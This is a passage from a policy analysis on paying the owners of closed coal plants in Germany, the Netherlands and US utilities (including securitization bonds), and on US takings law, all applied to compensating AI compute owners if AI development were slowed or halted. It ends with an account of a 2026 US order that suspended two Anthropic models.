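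LEAG also loses the formula payment for any unit it closes before the legal date, unless the government has brought that date forward. Under the original law, a company could close a plant early and keep all its compensation. The new rule gives LEAG some reason to keep a struggling plant open in case prices recover, though that reason is weak if the plant has no realistic chance of making a profit.

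A formula like this could be useful for AI compute, whose future earnings are even harder to predict than a lignite plant's. A government could base it on the market price of renting similar chips. The price distortion would probably be much larger, though, because a slowdown that closed many data centres could make the remaining chips scarce and expensive, or remove much of the demand for them.

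### Were the companies overpaid?

Estimates of what RWE lost by closing its lignite plants early differ by a factor of more than 50.

| Estimate | What it counts | RWE's loss |
|---|---|---|
| RWE, 2019 | Lost profits and extra costs | €8.7 billion |
| German government, 2022 | Profits of eight units up to 2026 | €2.2 billion |
| German government, 2020 | Profits of all units, as late as 2061 | €1.5 billion |
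| The 2020 model without four units | Profits of units closing by 2030 | €0.64 billion |
| Book value in March 2030 | Two units not yet written off | €0.57 billion |
| Greenpeace | Profits under corrected assumptions | at most €0.15 billion |

Greenpeace also put LEAG's loss at €189 million at most. According to the European Commission, Greenpeace reached these figures by changing three assumptions in the government's original calculation. It used less favourable prices for power and carbon, subtracted the fixed costs a company saves by closing a plant, and counted three years of lost profit instead of four or five. Greenpeace took the three-year limit from a study by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute.

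The government's 2022 calculation made changes similar to two of these. It counted no more than about three years of profit for each unit and included fixed costs, using figures from a later Öko-Institut study. The resulting loss was still at least 14 times larger than Greenpeace's, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from the energy crisis. Both figures could be reasonable for their own dates. But the parties agreed the sum in 2020, so it is fairer to judge it by what they could have expected then. By that standard, €2.6 billion looks too high if only lost profits are counted.

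The best argument in RWE's favour is that closing its mines early made them more expensive to restore. A study for the government estimated the extra cost at €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, according to the European Commission. Most of this came from the decision to preserve the Hambach Forest, which protesters had occupied to stop RWE digging it up. Preserving it meant RWE had to move huge amounts of earth from elsewhere to stabilise the pit. If these estimates are right, RWE may not have been overpaid. The Commission never tested them, because it considered RWE's lost profits sufficient to justify the compensation.

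LEAG's case was weaker. The same study put the extra cost of its mines in Lusatia at only €14 million to €35 million, and Vattenfall, the previous owner of the business, had planned to close some units at about the dates in the law. LEAG replied that it had made new plans after buying the business in 2016. It put its own losses at about €2 billion, including staff costs and the reduced value of its mines but excluding any lost power profits.

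In *Entschädigungen für Kraftwerksstilllegungen nach KVBG*, a legal opinion for the environmental group ClientEarth, Ziehm criticised the payments as state help with duties that mining law already imposed on the operators. The contract does require the companies to spend the money on restoring their mines. The government replied that it would compensate only the costs that early closure had added, and that the companies remained responsible for the rest.

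Critics also argued that the payments could keep old plants open, because the market would have closed many of them sooner. In 2024 Bernhard Herrmann, a Green member of parliament, predicted that the growth of renewable energy would push coal plants out of the market before 2038 anyway. If he is right, LEAG will receive little or nothing under its formula, while RWE keeps its full €2.6 billion.

By paying, the government also avoided years of lawsuits, including a possible treaty claim by LEAG's foreign owners, and gained an exit date that companies, unions and regional governments had accepted. That was worth something, but probably not billions if the Commission was right that German courts would have awarded no compensation.

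### The larger payments to coal regions

The companies received only a small part of what Germany set aside for leaving coal. A separate law provides up to €40 billion for coal regions by 2038, about nine times the maximum compensation for the two lignite companies. The money pays for things like railways, research institutes and new industries. The government also budgeted nearly €5 billion for income support that older coal workers who lose their jobs can receive until they retire.

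This aid and the payments to owners overlap somewhat, since part of LEAG's money is also meant for workers. The Netherlands shows what may happen when a government refuses to pay most owners.

### The Dutch coal ban

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal to generate electricity. The three newest plants, opened only in about 2015, could burn coal until the end of 2029, and an older plant until the end of 2024. Owners could switch to another fuel, such as wood, but the law offered them no general compensation.

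The exception was Vattenfall's Hemweg plant in Amsterdam, which had to stop almost immediately. The Dutch government paid €52.5 million in compensation, or about €80 million per GW, not far above the average in Germany's first auction. ClientEarth told the European Commission that Hemweg was the only Dutch plant to receive compensation because it was the only one without a transition period.

RWE and another German company, Uniper, sued. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague rejected their claims. The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but held that the companies could have foreseen measures against coal when they invested and had been given enough time to adapt.

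Both companies had also filed claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, the agreement Vattenfall had used against Germany. RWE sought about €1.4 billion and Uniper about €1 billion. Uniper dropped its case as a condition of its rescue by the German government. RWE's case ended after Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that EU law did not allow it.

The Dutch government had less success buying out a plant. In 2021 it offered the owner of the Onyx plant in Rotterdam up to €212.5 million to close it early. The owner was interested at first but turned the money down in 2022, after power prices rose.

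The result makes the German payments harder to defend. RWE must end almost all its lignite power in Germany by March 2030 and stop burning coal in the Netherlands by the end of 2029, but only Germany is paying it billions. The Dutch approach was easier to carry out, though, because the country had only a few coal plants and no coal mines, while lignite supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity and supported whole regions. The Dutch law also gave the newest plants ten years' notice, which is longer than the useful life of an AI chip. A sudden halt to AI development would be more like the closure of the Hemweg plant, for which the Netherlands did pay.

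### What other countries have paid

More than half of the countries that had pledged to phase out coal power had plans to compensate companies, workers or regions, according to *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended to major emitters* (Nacke, Vinichenko, Cherp and colleagues, 2024). The 23 countries with these plans had about 16 percent of the world's coal capacity and had planned payments of roughly $200 billion. About half the money came through international schemes, such as the EU's Just Transition Fund and the partnerships through which rich countries help South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal.

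Countries with more ambitious pledges tended to pay more. Most of the money went to national and regional governments or to companies, and only a small share went directly to workers. The $200 billion is therefore not an estimate of the cost of buying out owners. In Germany, the planned payments to regions are far larger than those to the lignite companies.

The study's title calls compensation necessary, but its evidence is only a correlation. Countries that depend heavily on coal have more people to compensate and more opponents to win over, so they might pay more even if payment made little difference. The Netherlands exited fairly fast and paid very little. Still, countries with a lot of coal to close have generally not tried to do it without compensation, which is some evidence that compensation matters.

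Nacke and colleagues also estimated what it would cost China and India to provide compensation on a similar scale. The two countries have more than half the world's coal plants and no plan to close them all. Compensation would total about $2.4 trillion if they closed plants fast enough to limit global warming to 2°C, and about $3.2 trillion for 1.5°C. The lower figure is about 12 times what all 23 countries had planned to pay.

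## How does utility securitization pay for retired power plants, and could it work for AI?

Germany's government paid the owners of closed plants mainly for lost profits. In many US states, a utility that closes a plant early can recover the plant's book value from its electricity customers through securitization. The utility sells bonds to get the unrecovered cost back at once, and customers repay the bonds through a legally guaranteed charge. This repays the owner without adding to public debt, and it can lower electricity bills. But it depends on customers who can't leave, which AI companies don't have.

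### Why a utility keeps an old plant open

A regulated US utility usually has a monopoly in its area, and a state commission sets its prices. Customers repay the cost of a power plant much like a loan. They pay the running costs, a share of the original investment each year, and a return on whatever they have not yet repaid, according to *Using Securitization to Unlocking Benefits for Customers, Utilities, and the State Economy*, a policy brief from about 2017 in the Missouri regulator's files. The brief put that return at 10 to 11 percent, when a typical loan cost 4 to 5 percent.

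The utility makes its profit from this return, so it wants a large rate base (the assets on which the regulator allows a return). It therefore has a reason to keep an old plant running even when a new one could produce cheaper power.

If the plant closes early, the regulator can let the utility collect the remaining cost faster, usually over four to seven years, but bills then rise sharply. The regulator can also keep the original schedule, but customers will object to paying a return on a plant that produces nothing, and a later commission may reduce that return. *Securitization in Action*, a 2022 article by the energy nonprofit RMI, reports that US customers were still committed to repaying over $100 billion of coal assets in 2020.

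### From state law to the customer's bill

Securitization starts with a state law, because investors won't lend cheaply for 20 years based on a decision that the next commission could reverse. RMI's *Electricity Affordability Toolkit* (2025) counts 13 states with such laws, most of which require the plant to retire.

The utility then asks its regulator for a financing order, which approves the bonds and the charge that will repay them. North Carolina's current statute, *Financing for certain storm and coal plant retirement recovery costs*, gives the regulator 135 days to decide. The regulator must find that customers will pay less than they would under ordinary repayment, and that the bonds are expected to produce the lowest charge market conditions allow.

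The charge appears separately on every customer's bill, and customers can't avoid it by switching to another electricity supplier. At least once a year, the utility adjusts the charge so that it raises enough to repay the bonds, and the regulator may check only the arithmetic. If some customers move away or use less power, the others pay more. Once the utility has issued the bonds, the regulator can't cancel or reduce the charge, and the state promises not to interfere unless it fully compensates the investors.

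Next, the utility sells the right to collect the charge to a separate company that exists only for this purpose. That company sells the bonds and uses the proceeds to pay the utility. Because the separate company owns the right to the charge, the utility's creditors can't seize the money if the utility goes bankrupt. These protections usually earn the bonds a AAA rating, the highest. The state owes investors nothing if the charge falls short.

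The utility now has its money back. In Michigan, it must use the proceeds to repay its debt or return money to its shareholders. The plant also leaves the rate base, so customers stop paying a return on it. They receive a credit on their bills until the regulator next resets prices.

### Who gains from the cheaper repayment?

Suppose a utility closes a plant with $500 million still to recover, and customers repay this in equal yearly amounts over 20 years.

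| How customers repay | Rate | Yearly payment | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant stays in the rate base | 9% | $54.8 million | $1,095 million |
| The utility securitizes the balance | 4% | $36.8 million | $736 million |
| The regulator ends the return | 0% | $25.0 million | $500 million |

Securitization saves customers $18 million a year compared with the usual return, mostly because they no longer pay for shareholders' profit and the tax on it. Suppose lenders provided half of the $500 million at 4.5 percent, and shareholders provided the other half and are allowed to earn 10 percent after tax. If the tax rate is 25 percent, customers have to pay 13.3 percent on the shareholders' half, which makes the average about 9 percent. In the first year, besides the repayment, they would pay about $11 million in interest, $25 million in profit and $8 million in tax. With the bonds,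 they would pay only $20 million in interest.

Saber Partners, which advises regulators on these bonds, breaks down the saving in a similar example in its *Utility Recovery Bond (URB) Market Update* (2025). It attributes 55 percent to removing the shareholders' return, 33 percent to lower income tax and only 2 percent to lower interest rates. Part of the customers' saving may therefore be lost tax revenue, unless the shareholders earn taxable profits on the money elsewhere.

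Shareholders lose less than the full $25 million a year, because they get $250 million back and can invest it elsewhere. If they could earn the same return at the same risk, they would lose almost nothing. Utilities' reluctance to use securitization suggests that the regulated return is usually better than the alternatives.

Securitization also protects shareholders from the last outcome in the table. Investors who require a 9 percent return would value $25 million a year for 20 years at about $228 million, so a utility that expects its regulator to cut the return may prefer to take $500 million now.

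### How Michigan's savings shrank

In 2019 Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, agreed to close two coal units at its Karn plant in 2023, eight years earlier than planned. The following year it asked for permission to sell up to $702.8 million in bonds to recover what customers still owed for the units. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's order (2020), the company expected to pay 1.776 percent interest on the bonds, compared with the 7.40 percent return, including tax, in its ordinary prices. It calculated that customers would save about $126 million in present value, with some saving at any bond rate below 6.829 percent.

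Some accounts, including the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan's *Consumers Energy's Application for a Financing Order Approving the Securitization of Costs*, describe the $126 million as a yearly saving. That can't be right, because repaying the full $702.8 million over eight years at 7.4 percent would cost only about $120 million a year.

Consumers Energy's *Form 8-K* (2023) reports that the regulator approved $677.7 million and the company sold $646 million of bonds in December 2023. Interest rates had risen sharply by then. Interest payments in a July 2025 filing (Consumers Energy, 2025) imply a rate of about 5.55 percent on the bonds the company was repaying at the time. Under the company's original assumptions, that rate would have reduced the saving from $126 million to roughly $35 million.

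The same filing put the cost to customers at $115.9 million for the year to September 2026. It proposed charging households about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.70 a month for a household using 658 kilowatt-hours. Customers were still paying in April 2026, when the charge brought in $8.5 million, according to Consumers Energy's *Monthly Servicer’s Certificate* (2026).

A longer loan can also make the saving look larger. An expert for Michigan's attorney general calculated that repaying the Karn bonds over 14 years instead of eight would increase the saving by $56.5 million in present value, although customers would pay more interest in total. The saving grows because the calculation discounts future payments at 7.4 percent, while the bonds were expected to cost less than 2 percent, so postponing a payment always looks like a gain.

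Saber Partners warns of a "savings trap". AAA securitization bonds will almost always cost less than a utility's usual mix of debt and shareholders' money, so beating that mix on cost doesn't prove that customers got a good price. The firm would compare the bonds with other AAA corporate bonds, and says that recent securitization bonds have paid investors too much. Its point is sound, though it sells advice on these deals and so has a commercial interest in closer scrutiny.

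Part of the dispute is over whether the bonds should count as asset-backed securities, a label that Saber Partners says puts off many buyers. Critics blame the current classification for billions in extra costs, according to *Utility group EEI backs recovery bond reclassification that drives up electric bills* (Sturgis, 2026). The utilities' trade association has asked the federal securities regulator to keep the current classification.

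Securitization may save nothing when the original cost earned no return. Utilities normally pass fuel costs on without profit, so bonds that cover those costs have no shareholder return to replace. In October 2026 Virginia's regulator let the utility Dominion recover fuel costs through bonds. IEEFA's *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026) explains that customers will pay over seven years instead of 12 months. That makes their bills smaller at first, but it also adds interest, as Paullin notes in *Virginia regulators approve Dominion’s fuel cost recovery, securitization* (2026).

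### Should customers pay for a bad investment?

Securitization returns the utility's investment even if the plant turned out to be a mistake. Missouri's Rush Island coal plant is a hard case. It operated for years in violation of the Clean Air Act, and its owner, Ameren, closed it in October 2024 instead of installing court-ordered pollution controls, according to KBIA's *Ameren Missouri reaches agreement with federal prosecutors to offset clean air violations* (2024).

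Two months later, Ameren sold bonds to recover the plant's remaining cost. Ameren Missouri's *$476,121,000 Securitized Utility Tariff Bonds, Series 2024-A* (2024) sets the interest rate at 4.85 percent and schedules payments from October 2025 to October 2039. Ameren had assumed that the plant would run until 2039, so customers will be paying for about as long as they would have used the plant.

The state regulator decided that closing the plant was prudent. It also decided it did not have to judge the earlier conduct that led to the court case, according to an Ameren filing reposted by FinancialReports. A separate court order requires Ameren to spend $61 million on projects to offset the pollution. A Sierra Club campaigner told St. Louis Public Radio (2023) that the group supported using securitization to close coal plants, as long as Ameren reinvested the money in renewable energy.

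Supporters usually reply that regulators approved these investments when the utilities made them. Chris Hansen, a Colorado legislator who sponsored the state's securitization bill, told Utility Dive in 2019 that forcing shareholders to absorb the cost would lead to a lawsuit the state would probably lose, and that the coal plants might stay open. He also pointed out that shareholders still lose their future return under securitization.

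This is a reasonable defence of paying for a plant that new technology has made uneconomic. It is much weaker for Rush Island, where the owner's violations helped cause the closure. A regulator could repay the ordinary construction cost and still make shareholders bear the part of the loss that their company caused, though separating the two would be difficult.

### Why utilities rarely use it

Utilities have rarely used securitization to pay for retired coal plants, which would be surprising if it benefited everyone. Saber Partners counts 108 utility securitizations since 1997, worth $87.4 billion, of which seven, worth $2.2 billion, paid for retired coal plants. Most of the rest covered the costs of storms, wildfires and opening electricity markets to competition.

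This is partly because most states leave the decision to the utility. Power Magazine's *Understanding How Securitization Can Help with Power Plant Retirements* reports that Brad Viator of the utilities' trade association compared securitization to bankrupting a single asset, and warned that a company that used it for many plants could find it harder to raise money. A 2026 Colorado bill, aimed partly at the troubled Comanche 3 coal plant, would let the regulator order a utility to use the bonds. Clare Valentine of the environmental group Western Resource Advocates supported the bill because utilities "have incentives to avoid securitization", according to The Gazette's *Colorado regulators could force Xcel customers to pay for troubled plant* (2026). An opponent from a free-market think tank replied that forcing utilities to write down losses the government had created would turn a tool for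 protecting customers into one for pursuing policy goals.

Utilities are more willing to agree if they can reinvest the money, because they can earn a return on any new plants they own. When Public Service Company of New Mexico closed its San Juan coal plant and replaced it with renewable energy, its customers saved nearly $80 million in 2023, by RMI's estimate. The savings came from both cheaper power and cheaper financing.

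RMI objects that state laws allow utilities to reinvest in gas plants, which may also become uneconomic and leave customers paying for a second stranded asset. Ron Lehr, a former Colorado regulator, suggests letting the utility own only some of the replacement power and making it compete to supply the rest. This would limit the risk but make the bargain less attractive to the utility.

### North Carolina's move from half to all

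The share of a plant's cost that qualifies for these bonds is a political choice. In October 2021, North Carolina passed a law that let the bonds cover 50 percent of a retiring coal plant's remaining book value, according to the earlier rule on Justia, a legal database. The state's current statute allows 100 percent. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2025-78* (2025) raised the limit on 29 July 2025, when the legislature overrode the governor's veto. The same law removed an interim deadline for cutting carbon emissions.

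Under the old limit, the utility could not refinance the other half with low-interest bonds, but it would normally recover that half through ordinary prices, so shareholders did not necessarily lose it. In the $500 million example, securitizing half the balance and repaying the rest at 9 percent would cost customers about $45.8 million a year, compared with $36.8 million if the bonds covered the whole balance.

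The higher limit could therefore save customers $9 million a year at the shareholders' expense. But the current statute forbids the regulator from requiring utilities to issue the bonds, so whether customers benefit depends on how much the utility chooses to securitize. RMI, by contrast, describes the 2021 law as requiring utilities to securitize half.

### What AI companies lack

Securitization does not work for some power plants. In many states, companies called merchant generators sell electricity in a competitive market, and no customer has to pay for their plants. Mike O'Boyle, then at the research firm Energy Innovation, told Utility Dive that the bonds depend on customers' obligation to pay, so they would not be secure in such markets.

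Cloud companies are in the same position as merchant generators. If a government let one of them add a 20-year charge to its bills, many customers would switch to a competitor. If the charge applied to every domestic company, some customers would rent chips abroad.

A more basic problem is that AI customers don't already owe anything for a closed data centre. In the power plant example, the bonds save money because customers would otherwise have to repay $500 million with a 9 percent return. No regulator has promised such a return to the owners of AI compute. Bonds could make compensation cheaper to finance, but it would still be a new cost that somebody would have to agree to bear.

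Utilities also have to justify their costs to a regulator before customers pay. This produces a reasonably reliable figure for what remains unrecovered, although the Karn case shows that the parties may still argue over millions. Nobody has checked the cost of AI data centres in this way, so the government would have to start from the companies' own accounts, which depend on how long each company assumes its chips will last. It might also find that the owner had already recovered its investment through high profits.

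### Who could pay instead of electricity customers?

One option is a levy on compute, such as a fee for each hour a licensed AI chip is in use. This could work fairly well under a plan that keeps most chips running in monitored data centres, because the government would know where the chips were and owners would have few ways to avoid the fee. If limits on new chips made the remaining ones more valuable, the levy would also take money from owners who gained and give it to those who lost.

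But the levy would become unreliable as the slowdown became stricter. Repaying the $5.67 billion loss on the data centre from the first section over ten years at 4 percent would take about $700 million a year. If one million chips elsewhere each run for 8,000 hours a year, a levy of about 9 cents per chip-hour would raise enough. If a stricter rule then idles three quarters of those chips, the levy must rise to about 35 cents, which could drive away more users. Electricity customers can absorb such increases because most of them keep using electricity, but a slowdown might deliberately reduce the use of AI chips. Compensating every owner would also require a much larger levy.

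The levy could also give the government a financial reason to keep chips running. A finance ministry that needed the revenue to repay bonds might resist a tighter limit, even if safety officials thought it necessary.

Taxpayers are a more dependable source of money, especially for a halt. A national government could borrow directly, without a separate company or a special charge to reassure investors, and could repay the debt from general taxes even if no AI chips were running. But direct compensation would be harder politically. Securitization bonds stay out of the state budget, whereas the legislature would have to approve a visible payment to some of the world's richest companies.

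A government could combine the two by guaranteeing the bonds and using a levy to recover as much of the cost as possible. Taxpayers would then bear the risk that the levy fell short. This risk might be acceptable in a moderate slowdown, but in a complete halt the levy would raise almost nothing.

### Power plants and lines built for data centres

Securitization could be directly useful for the electricity infrastructure that utilities build to serve data centres. If a slowdown left a new power plant or transmission line without its main user, the utility would have captive customers and an investment it had not fully recovered, as it does when a coal plant closes early.

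Customers could owe large amounts for a plant that closes early. *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project* (Howland, 2026) reports that South Carolina's regulator approved a $5 billion gas plant in June 2026 without the cost cap the Sierra Club had requested. If a plant of that size lost all its value just after opening, repaying it over 20 years would cost customers about $548 million a year at 9 percent, or $368 million with bonds at 4 percent.

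Most power plants would keep some value, because they could serve other customers or replace an older plant. A power line to a remote data centre may have no other use.

Electricity customers in South Carolina had to cover $9 billion in costs for the cancelled Summer nuclear plant, according to Inside Climate News' *Will ‘The Power Bill Reduction Act’ Make Electric Bills Go Down*. North Carolina's 2025 law now lets the utility Duke Energy charge customers for the financing costs of plants still under construction.

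Existing securitization laws may not cover assets stranded by an AI slowdown. North Carolina's law applies only to storm damage and an older type of coal plant, so it would not help with a new gas plant. Arizona's law is broader and includes a power plant that its owner has "retired, sold, abandoned, disposed of or otherwise removed from service". A state that wanted to use these bonds after a slowdown might have to amend its law first.

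Even with cheap bonds, households could end up paying for infrastructure that a data centre no longer needs. RMI notes that several states have exempted large new electricity users from securitization charges, because those users never benefited from the retired plants. That seems fair, and by the same reasoning households shouldn't have to pay for plants built mainly for data centres.

Large users may fight such charges anyway. Hemlock Semiconductor, Consumers Energy's largest single-site customer, appealed against paying for the Karn bonds, arguing that its special electricity rate exempted it. But by 2025 the utility's filing included a charge for customers on that rate, at a little under half the household price per kilowatt-hour.

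A utility can protect its other customers by making a data-centre company sign a long contract before construction begins. The contract could require minimum payments even if the site closes, with a deposit or guarantee in case the company goes bankrupt. The data-centre company would then bear the loss and might include those payments in its own claim for compensation.

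## Would a government have to pay owners if it halted AI development?

The US government would almost certainly have to pay owners if it seized their AI chips, but probably not if it banned large training runs or limited sales of new chips. The answer is less clear if it closed a data centre. In the US, as in Germany, the size of the owner's loss often matters less than whether the government takes over the property or only restricts its use.

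### How US courts identify a taking

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts originally applied it only to physical takings, such as building a fort on private land. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that a regulation could also be a taking if it went "too far", and judges have disagreed since then about where that limit lies.

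The government's duty to pay is clearest when it physically seizes property. If it takes possession of property, or makes the owner accept a permanent occupation, it must pay, however good its reasons and however small the loss. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to a cable television box on the roof of a New York apartment building. In 2015 it confirmed that the rule covers movable goods as well as land, in a case about a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent of it in one year.

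A regulation that leaves the owner in possession can also require payment if it destroys all economic use of the property, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two seaside lots, and the state then banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that the state owed compensation unless its property or nuisance law already ruled out what Lucas wanted to build. But it also suggested that owners of movable goods, such as chips, have less protection because they should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless.

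Courts judge most other regulations by the three factors of *Penn Central* (1978), a case that began when New York City refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. A court considers how much the owner loses, whether the regulation upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action, such as how closely it resembles a seizure. The station's owner lost, partly because it could keep using the building as before. The Supreme Court pointed to earlier cases in which owners had lost 75 percent and 87.5 percent of their property's value and received no compensation.

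*Per Se Non-Takings*, a Texas Law Review article, explains that commentators generally think owners do well under the fixed rules and badly under *Penn Central*. The article adds that the Supreme Court has been moving back towards fixed rules since about 2010, but that many of these rules favour the government. For example, taxes do not count as takings.

A pause would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value once a ban ends. Chips do not recover their value, and a 32-month pause would use up 44 percent of the six-year life of the equipment in the $10 billion data centre from the first section, so its owner would have a better argument than the landowners did.

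### Dangerous businesses and emergencies

A government that halted AI development would probably rely on *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) to argue that it need not pay owners. Peter Mugler built a brewery when beer was legal in Kansas, and the state later banned brewing. The brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed Mugler nothing, because a legislature may ban a use of property that it considers harmful to public health, morals or safety. In 1919 the Court also rejected a claim over a federal ban on selling liquor, noting that distillers had seven months to sell their stock.

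Since *Lucas*, a state that bans a use of land and thereby removes all the land's value can no longer avoid paying the owner just by declaring the use harmful. The law on movable goods is less settled. When the federal government banned bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire much faster, owners had to destroy them or hand them in. In *Lane v. United States*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to dismiss an owner's takings claim, although appeals courts have rejected similar ones.

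Governments also have more freedom in emergencies. The US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners had no right to payment. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. It owed those owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines, but it had to pay when it took over coal mines during the war to prevent strikes.

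The emergency cases would be difficult to rely on because they involved an immediate threat. An AI slowdown would probably happen in peacetime, and the main danger might come from systems that nobody has built yet. *Mugler* is more useful because it requires only that a legislature reasonably judge an activity to be harmful.

### How the rules would apply to AI compute

If the government took possession of AI chips, it would have to pay for them. Scher and colleagues seem to expect this, since they suggest that the United States might use eminent domain, the power to buy property without the owner's consent, to gather chips into monitored facilities, with compensation for the owners.

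The treaty might not require governments to buy the chips, though. A rule could require chips to be kept in a monitored building but let the owner choose the building and keep renting out the chips. A court might treat that as a regulation and leave the owner to pay for the move. If the government chose the site and decided who could use the chips, the rule would look much more like a seizure. Inspections alone probably would not make the rule a taking, because the Supreme Court has said that ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings.

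If the government seized a data centre, it would normally owe the owner market value but not forgone profit. For the data centre in the earlier example, that would be about $9.5 billion if chips stay scarce and about $4 billion if they don't. A court would try to ignore price changes caused by the seizure plan. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without it.

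A government is less likely to have to pay if it closes a data centre but leaves the owner in possession. The owner could still sell the land and move or sell the chips, so the loss would rarely be total. In the example, $1 billion of value remains after closure, so the owner loses 75 percent of the lower market value or 89 percent of the higher one. Courts have often refused to compensate losses of that size.

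An owner would have a better chance of compensation if the government closed one company's site and let similar ones continue, since the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear a cost that everyone should share. Short notice would also help the owner. The government would reply that investors had known for years that many experts wanted strict limits on AI. That argument is stronger against someone who bought chips in 2026 than against someone who built a data centre in 2021. Payment for a general closure is possible but unlikely.

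A ban on large training runs would make payment even less likely, as long as companies could keep running their existing models. The chips would still earn money, much as Grand Central remained a working station. AI developers would lose the profits they expected from future models, but the Supreme Court has called lost future profits a weak basis for a takings claim. If a developer had to abandon a half-finished model that had already cost billions, that loss would be its best argument for payment, though a court would probably compare it with the value of the whole business.

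A cap on new chip sales is the measure least likely to require payment. Chip makers have no general right to a market for their products, and US governments have long restricted trade without compensating sellers. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and the government did not compensate it. If the government instead took finished chips from Nvidia, it would have to pay for them.

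Companies that rent compute from others would have a weaker claim than the owners under any of these measures. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, which left a customer without steel it had contracted to buy at a low price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract, so it owed the customer nothing. An AI developer whose rented chips the government seized would face the same problem, even if it still owed rent.

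### Model weights and trade secrets

An AI developer's most valuable property may be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026), weights depend almost entirely on trade-secret law for protection. Copyright requires a human author, and patents do not cover abstract ideas or general technical know-how. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public.

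The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it assessed competitors' products. The Court held that this could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the agency might use it, in return for permission to sell its pesticides. Much of the owner's right came from the government's guarantee, as it did with Germany's nuclear plants.

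A halt to training would leave a company's trade secrets intact, whereas an order to publish model weights would destroy them and give the company a strong claim for compensation. Even then, the law is uncertain. Musser found only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was unconstitutional. One called it a total loss of property, while the other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land and relied on *Penn Central* instead.

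AI companies have begun to use this argument. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI has appealed.

MIRI's treaty would go much further than the California law. For training runs between its two thresholds, companies would have to give an international body their training code, supervised access to their data, and copies of the model on request. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data, and a secret can survive confidential inspection. But an American company could reasonably doubt that its methods would stay secret, and it could claim compensation if they leaked.

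Musser suggests that regulators avoid promising secrecy they may not be able to keep, and create an arbitration process to value companies' claims. The Supreme Court accepted such a process in *Monsanto*. Having an arbitration process makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law, and a government could use a similar one to value chips. Musser also thinks the exceptions for emergencies and public health might cover some disclosures about safety testing, though no court has ruled on this for AI.

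### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States forced a leading AI company to withdraw its best models in June 2026 and paid it no compensation. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that hackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

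The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

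It was also unclear whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. The model weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user receives only an answer. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's likely reading of its rules is a considerable stretch. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and noted that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

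The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The wartime steel case suggests that this right would have done little to support a claim for compensation.

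Anthropic did not join the lawsuit and does not appear to have claimed compensation. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government new models to test before release and to assign research teams to its security concerns, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

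A takings claim by Anthropic would probably have failed. The company kept its model weights, could sell its other models throughout, and could offer both affected models again after 18 days. The order covered only foreign nationals, so the government could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans, though the company had no practical alternative at short notice. Anthropic had also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, which would have made it harder to claim that it had not expected them to have that power.

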